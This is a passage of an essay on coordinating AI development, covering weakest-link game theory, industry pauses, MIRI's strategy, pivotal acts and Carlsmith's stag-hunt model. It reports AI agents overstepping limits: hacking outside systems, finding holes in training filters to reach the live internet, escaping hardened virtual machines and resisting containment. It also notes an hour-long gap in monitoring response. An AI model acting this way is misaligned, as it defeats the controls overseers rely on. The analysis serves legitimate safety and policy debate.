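| Correct use of that method in every powerful system | The least careful developer |
| Early detection of dangerous abilities | The best testers, if they can examine every model |
| No theft of a dangerous model | The developer with the weakest security |
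| No system that people can't control | The least careful developer |

Suppose there are five developers, and each is careful with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is careful is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. The chance that all five are careful is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one takes a reckless risk. The chance of disaster is lower than 41%, because a careless developer may get lucky. With ten developers, the chance that all are careful falls to 35%.

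A common factor would bring the two figures closer together. If the five were always careful or careless together, both chances would be 90%. Developers' failures in 2026 seem related. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that after one of Meta's models hacked another organization's system, Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, and Anthropic's incidents also happened in tests built by an outside partner.

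When the outcome depends on the weakest link, it makes sense to help the worst performer. If four developers are each careful with probability 0.95 and a fifth with probability 0.5, the chance that all five are careful is 41%. Making one of the first four perfect raises it to 43%, while bringing the fifth up to 0.95 raises it to 77%. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, found a similar result in a more general model, in which making it cheaper for even one person to contribute benefits everyone. A developer with a good safety method therefore has a reason to give it to its rivals.

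Hirshleifer also predicted that people would leave less of the work to others under a weakest-link rule, because others can't make up for one person's shortfall. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and strongly confirmed it.

AI companies do almost the opposite. They pay for alignment research but find it very hard to hold back. A landowner who neglects the sea wall saves a little work but gets flooded with everyone else, whereas a developer that neglects safety may win customers from its rivals and may not believe the danger is real.

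### The case for a careful few

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Carlsmith points to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips. Governments that controlled this supply could keep most of the world from building such AI for a while, so that only a handful of developers would have to be careful.

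Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, where one developer slows down by itself, from collective restraint, where several slow down because of an agreement or an outside authority. An individual developer can "burn a lead", which means using the extra time it has from being ahead to work on safety. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It could then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results for those still racing.

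A developer can restrain itself without anyone's permission and without a powerful body to police everyone else. But a developer that uses its lead to slow down gains only as much time as the lead lasts, and one that drops out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before.

Restraint by many actors doesn't always need a treaty either. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Scientists in most countries barely pursue human cloning, though no explicit agreement between countries forbids it. Grace also complains that people who worry about AI treat any commercial incentive as irresistible and any pause that can't last forever as worthless.

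The complaint is fair, and a two-year delay could be very useful. But cloning never had companies worth more than a trillion dollars behind it, so it is weak evidence of how long restraint would last in AI.

### How long a lead lasts

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the leading models by some months. Their developers can't recall them once people have copies, and users can remove the safeguards. So if a leading company discovers that a level of ability is dangerous, it may have less than a year before anyone can download a model at that level.

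Better algorithms also help followers catch up, even if they can't get more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current performance after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, because fewer people would be working on it. AI that does AI research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, the developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need only 13 months.

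Followers can also take or copy the leaders' work. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody leaked it to the public within about a week. Another method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown, but the problem is real for anyone who hopes to use a lead for safety work.

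The nearest rival matters most to a company deciding whether to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in late 2026, so neither could pause for long without falling behind the other. Both were further ahead of everyone else than of each other, so they could slow down for longer if they did it together.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even five conscientious developers can produce a bad decision. Suppose a new kind of system would do more harm than good, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. If any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong.

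Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions, for fear of helping Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April, and within days German physicists had written to their government about nuclear explosives. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when a committee began screening papers for American journals.

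If the five developers voted and went ahead only with a majority, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41% to under 1%. This assumes their mistakes are independent. In practice they use similar tests and all hope to sell the product, so a vote would help less. They would also have to let competitors decide what they could build, which companies dislike and competition law may forbid.

### OpenAI's pauses

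In July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted what its models could do inside its research systems. Altman later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also stopped some training for two weeks. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued. The company had also found early signs that its upcoming Astra model could carry out extremely serious cyberattacks.

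OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and monitor them more closely. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This may be a bigger sacrifice than the pause, because it is ongoing and a less careful rival can use the same computing power to build a better model.

Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic may have been just as careful, since a company with better safeguards has less need to stop, but outsiders had no good way to tell which company was right.

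The August work left a gap. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a hole in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until 1 October. It expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

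OpenAI then made larger changes. Its frontier models no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The search was worth doing, but it also shows how much a well-funded company had missed even after stopping specifically to look for such problems.

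OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also stops the models if the system itself fails. But the August procedures aim for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting suspicious activity, then give staff another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour.

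OpenAI now also thinks companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

These pauses are real examples of individual restraint, and no law required them. But the two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, and OpenAI spent them mostly on containment. Altman had said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and fixing misalignment could take much longer than repairing a network.

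### From public statements to a lawsuit

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As The Decoder notes, the statement doesn't call for a pause, and its central point is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

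On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit may well fail, because American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and executives can say similar things without having made one. It could still make company lawyers nervous about the joint commitments that collective restraint requires.

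In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something much closer to an agreement, in which developers would promise not to take their models past a common limit until they could better understand and monitor them, and would check one another's safety claims. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman quickly endorsed the idea, though he had said earlier that no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do. The two positions are compatible if a company keeps its own minimum standard and agrees to do more when others join in.

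Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, identifies a technical problem with comparing models, because companies divide text into pieces differently and Anthropic uses more pieces per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 80. A model that divides the passage into 100 pieces averages 0.8 per piece, while one that divides it into 120 averages 0.67 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of letters would fix this. Manheim acknowledges that Pachocki wants to use other measurements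 too, but rivals would have to agree on all such details for a common limit to mean anything.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors by pausing. A company in that position has a commercial reason to want everyone else to pause too, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

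### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

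OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic is right about this, since OpenAI's September incident happened during training, long before any release.

The employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and Axios's account doesn't show how many share their view. If they are right, though, the competent minority has a problem that would remain even if its rivals improved. The companies that seem most careful also have the most powerful models, so one of them could be the weakest link.

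### What a careful company needs from governments

Some of the effective agencies McDonnell studied were in weak states, and officers such as Petrov made good decisions inside flawed military systems. But unlike Ghana's best agencies, AI companies can lose customers to competitors, and Anthropic has also had public shareholders to satisfy since November.

Staff can push a company the other way. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI when it announced its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. He expected the strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. The most worried employees may leave first, which would make the company less careful just as its work becomes more dangerous.

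A rule that applied to every developer would relieve much of this pressure. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Amodei has suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch. A review before launch would come too late for dangers that arise in training, but the mandatory safety cases Carlsmith favours would cover those too. A regulator could keep companies' secrets because it wouldn't be competing with them. A careful company would also no longer lose ground by paying for monitoring that its rivals skip.

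Such a rule would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit don't need to agree on one themselves. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for sharing safety methods, but it may not be enough for a joint promise to stop training.

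A competent minority still depends on the government to bind everyone else. President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A rule that binds only American companies would leave the same problem between countries. Carlsmith is much less hopeful about solving it there, partly because no regulator is neutral. If the United States had to show international inspectors that its next model was safe, it might reveal how the model works, and an inspector could pass this on to a secret project elsewhere that the agreement was meant to stop. Policing secret research more closely would require frightening amounts of surveillance and could give a few people too much power.

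Carlsmith still thinks that a large coalition of countries could use its control over chips to prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. No company could gain that much time by using up a lead of a few months.

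## How beliefs about adequacy change what people do about AI

People who worry about AI can work through governments, join a company that builds it, or try to solve the problem with a small group of their own. Someone who expects officials to understand the danger in time will probably work through governments. Joining a company makes more sense for someone who thinks one company can be much better run than the institutions around it. Forming a small group mostly appeals to people who expect everybody else to fail.

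A high estimate of the risk doesn't settle whether to favor government intervention. In the comments on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to explain the institute's thinking, one reader pointed out that you can think disaster very likely and still expect governments to make it more likely. You can also think the risk is moderate and want the state to end the race. How governments compare with companies matters more, for instance in how well each would come to understand alignment.

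The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a good case to follow because it has changed its mind several times and explained why.

### From alignment research to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), he later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It spent several years building a community of people concerned about existential risk, moved to the theory of AI agents in 2013, and began a research programme involving more engineering in 2017. In December 2020, Soares reported that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

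Even if alignment research had succeeded, one group's aligned AI wouldn't have stopped another group from building a misaligned one. Yudkowsky's answer was a pivotal act, in which the first group with a powerful aligned AI uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He meant it as an illustration of how drastic the act would have to be, not as a finished plan.

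A pivotal act would turn a weakest-link problem, in which every developer has to be careful forever, into a best-shot problem, in which one competent group has to succeed once. That is very attractive to anyone who thinks most institutions are hopeless.

But Yudkowsky also thought that an AI weak enough to be safe even if alignment is unsolved would be too weak to stop everybody else. Critch quotes this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it. The group would therefore have to align a very powerful system, probably in a hurry, before using it.

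### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A group with such a plan would have to hire people willing to sabotage other companies, and outsiders would reasonably not want to work with it. As the group grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the AI before rivals could defend themselves. Those rivals would also have a new reason to race, since they would know that somebody intended to destroy their hardware.

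Critch accepts that humanity should have some way to shut down an AI that is out of control, perhaps with devices that disable computers without hurting people, but he objects to AI companies planning to do this themselves. He also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act leaves out a step. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everyone.

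Something like this happened after Anthropic announced Mythos, though it led the White House to review new models, not to halt anything.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch couldn't just list the problems with acting alone, but also had to show that they were worse than the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. In the exchange, which appears under *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, Wentworth put the advantage of acting alone at several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react, but he gave no calculation.

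Another reader asked what the group would do the day after it melted the GPUs. The reader argued that every government would treat the group as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. To make the act last, the group would need to defeat the world's armies or take over its governments, and an AI that could do this safely would be nearly as hard to build as a fully aligned one. Wentworth agreed that melting the chips once wouldn't count as pivotal. He suggested AI propaganda or tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs, but didn't claim that either was realistic.

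People turn to a pivotal act because they doubt institutions, but the act would need a small, secretive organization to govern the world competently, with nobody to correct its mistakes. This seems to me the best objection to the idea.

Critch's proposal has a similar weakness. He would like many states and companies to reach the same result piece by piece, for example by building a network of devices that shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is, and that vague plans sound less scary than they would be.

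### Dignity and log odds

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and proposed "death with dignity" as a goal. Although it was April Fools' Day, most of the post was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from someone who knew him, notes that he had been saying the same things for months. Others at his institute were less gloomy. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers gave estimates of the chance of failure ranging from 66% to 98%.

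Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so an action that doubles the odds always earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, but the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 17. Two people could therefore agree about how much a project improves the odds but disagree about whether it is worth a career. Yudkowsky hoped that counting this way would keep people working when success looked remote.

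He also warned against the common mistake of reasoning that "if that's true we're doomed anyway, so I'll assume it's false". People who do this once tend to do it again. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He advised people to keep planning for the world they expected and to be ready for surprises.

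The reply instead used a metaphor from card games. A player who is badly behind knows that most draws lose, but looks for the few that would win and plays as if one of them might come. In practice, this differs little from Yudkowsky's advice, since he also wanted people to keep trying to survive, though his phrase made that easy to miss.

### Asking governments for a halt

In 2023, GPT-4 proved more capable than some of the institute's staff had predicted, which made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. But the public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than the staff had thought possible. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

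MIRI then made policy and public communication its main work. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development "for a very long time".

Yudkowsky had already called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under a strictly enforced treaty. In their 2025 book, he and Soares also propose international monitoring of any cluster more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built an illegal data centre and refused to stop, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

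As a first step, MIRI's *The Problem* asks for an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down frontier AI projects if governments decide to. Governments would have to track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored places, and decide in advance who gives the order. MIRI hopes that people who don't expect extinction will also support this, since the same system would help with smaller accidents.

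The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) explains that the institute speaks bluntly because legislators work by compromise, and usually weaken a strong bill unless they truly believe that everyone, including their own children, will die without it. Advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that plenty of other organizations were already doing that, and that many people in them privately agreed with MIRI. California's AI safety law, which passed only in a weaker form after a veto, fits MIRI's fear of compromise. But the weaker law did pass, while no government has come close to the halt MIRI wants.

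Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the institute, disagreed with the change. She thought the institute's greater advantage was in research, and that it should produce technical arguments for regulators and the people running AI companies. She expected this to achieve more than hoping for major regulatory success within one to three years. Nearly three years later, there are a few binding laws, and none limits how capable a model may be, so she was mostly right about the timing.

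Commenting on the same update, one reader objected that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. A few failures by a small, like-minded group may be weak evidence of how hard a problem is.

Another reader feared that the institute would lose credibility if it told everybody that alignment is nearly impossible and companies then reported progress. People might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress turned out to be fake. Its staff replied that they should say what they believe, and that people should trust them less if they prove wrong. That reply is honest, but it doesn't help much when nobody can tell real progress from fake, as with Mythos 5.1's excellent results on the British test in 2026.

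### Is it consistent to appeal to inadequate governments?

In 2022, Soares saw little hope that governments would coordinate on AI. Less than two years later, his institute was asking them for something harder to achieve than a ban on gain-of-function research.

MIRI's main defence is that it called the appeal very unlikely to succeed, and added that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". If you think a halt has a 5% chance of working and alignment without one has a 1% chance, you should prefer the halt, however poor your opinion of governments. MIRI also avoids the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, because it doesn't pretend that governments are competent.

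A halt also requires different skills than a government programme to solve alignment would. To carry out a halt, officials would have to believe a warning, count chips and punish cheating. To run an alignment programme, they would have to pick out the few real experts from many people with strong incentives to exaggerate, and then let those experts reject every proposal if every proposal was bad. MIRI doesn't think a crash programme would manage this even with plenty of money, and calls the obstacle organizational as well as technical. It can therefore consistently judge governments unable to run an alignment programme but possibly able to carry out a halt.

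But if competence varies so much between tasks, a bad pandemic response is weaker evidence about how governments will handle AI than Soares took it to be. The institute can argue from a general factor of incompetence, or it can hope that governments will be much better at halting AI development than at most things, but each position weakens the other.

The length of the halt is a bigger difficulty. The institute thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, and it admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume, which would be another test of their competence. Soares therefore suggests that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on making people more intelligent or on copying human brains into computers. Regulators would find success easier to recognize, and the smarter humans could then work on alignment.

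Carlsmith thinks this would take too long. Biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, since somebody has to develop the methods, the enhanced people have to exist, and they then have to do the research at human speed. Copying brains might be quicker with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He doubts that governments could keep up a halt for decades, mainly because they can't easily check for secret work on better algorithms. The institute's appeal is therefore consistent, but its full plan needs governments to be frightened into acting once and then to stay competent through many changes of leadership.

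### Karnofsky and Greenblatt on doing with less

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, answered the talk of dignity in 2023 with an essay on "success without dignity". He thought humanity might avoid catastrophe without a conceptual breakthrough or an impressive response to the problem. Developers might get by with fairly basic measures, such as giving accurate feedback in training, testing models rigorously and using AI systems to check one another. The first systems of roughly human ability could then do much of the remaining safety work. He didn't think this was assured, and he wasn't arguing for complacency.

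His argument depends on the problem being fairly easy. For someone who believes this, a modest improvement in how one company tests its models could help a great deal, because doubling the odds of success adds the most to the probability when it starts near the middle. Someone who puts the chance of success at 1% has more reason to look for a plan that changes the whole situation, such as a halt. Much of the disagreement between people at companies and people at MIRI is about how hard the problem is, which evidence about governments can't settle.

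In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, offered a more practical way to think about adequacy. He sorted plans for dealing with misalignment by how much political will they need.

| Plan | How much will there is | Time it could buy for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government makes a lead for American companies a top priority | One to three years |
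| C | The leading company will spend its own lead on safety | Some months |
| D | A small group of staff at the leading company cares | Almost none |

Greenblatt thought C and D were more likely than A and B. The list is useful because people can act on it without deciding whether civilization as a whole is adequate. A treaty specialist can prepare for A, while an engineer who expects D works out which safety measures a couple of dozen people could carry out with little computing power and no authority to delay anything. Both can be right, because nobody knows which situation will arise.

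In late 2026 the United States was somewhere between C and D. OpenAI had paused some training for a few weeks, but it had little lead to give up. The chip controls look a bit like B, except that the government wanted the lead to win.

### Carlsmith's case for doing both

Carlsmith, writing in March 2026, wants serious effort on both restraint and technical alignment. He argues that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by slowing down. Anyone who accepts this and still opposes all restraint is, in his view, effectively planning to die in those scenarios. He thinks people are too quick to say that restraint will never happen, because political will could change a great deal once AI starts to transform ordinary life. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people, and Carlsmith agrees that an effort on that scale could well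 be enough.

He rejects going further and giving up technical work. If restraint lasts only a few years, somebody has to use those years for technical work, and if it never comes, technical work is most of what people can still do. Relying entirely on a ban makes sense only if you are confident that nothing short of a ban lasting decades can save us, and he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

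Restraint has drawbacks too, even if it works perfectly. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than those amounts. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do so.

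Suppose the risk from AI starts at 30%, and each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, the tenth by 0.8 and the eleventh by 0.64. Someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive would stop waiting after about ten years, while someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait about 19. If researchers used the time badly and removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the first year would cut it by 0.3 points, and only the person concerned with long-term survival would think that was worth the wait.

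In practice, he worries most that enforcing restraint would concentrate power. He also thinks a democracy that slowed down could lose its lead to a dictatorship. He wants people who campaign for restraint to admit such trade-offs and accept that a particular scheme might do more harm than good.

### When waiting is better than racing

Carlsmith thinks a race to build superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each wants to stay if the other stays, and otherwise to leave.

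In Carlsmith's two-country race, the risk of extinction was 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Whether to rush also depends on how good survival would be in each case. Carlsmith doesn't give numbers for this, so suppose survival is worth 1 if you lead, 0.5 if your rival leads, and 0.75 if neither rushes. If both rush, each country has an even chance of being first.

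If you both wait, your expected value is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If you rush alone, it is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and if your rival rushes alone, it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If you both rush, it is the average of those last two, or 0.35.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Let *p* be the chance that your rival waits. Waiting is worth 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and rushing is worth 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

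0.325*p* > 0.15

which means when *p* is above about 46%.

If two countries both see the game this way and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will wait, both rush and each gets 0.35. If each puts the chance at 50%, both wait and each gets 0.675. Ten percentage points more trust nearly doubles the value of the outcome. In either case both seem to have been right about the other, so pessimism about others can be self-fulfilling. President Trump's public refusal to slow down also gave China a reason not to slow down.

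A rival that thinks the danger from AI is imaginary will rush however optimistic others are. Pessimism about such a rival is correct, and the remedy is to persuade it that the danger is real.

Restraint also depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. If waiting together cut the risk only to 35%, it would be worth 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. That is less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so each side would rush even if it were certain that the other would wait. The game would then be a true prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement could help. Good alignment research can therefore make restraint more stable by lowering the risk further while both sides wait.

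Fear of the rival matters as well. If you valued a world led by your rival at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a shared one at 0.6, you would need to be 84% sure that your rival would wait before it made sense to wait yourself. Trust makes no difference when waiting is better whatever the rival does. This could happen if two rushed projects might fail in different ways, making it more dangerous for both to rush than for one. If that raised the risk to 80%, joining the race would be worth 0.15, compared with 0.2 for staying out.

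Waiting is harder to sustain with more players. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is 41%. Under the original values, that is already too low to justify waiting, even though each rival will probably wait.

Inspections could raise that chance even if no one became more trusting. But Carlsmith fears that the race would continue through secret work on algorithms, even if every country sincerely wanted everyone to stop.
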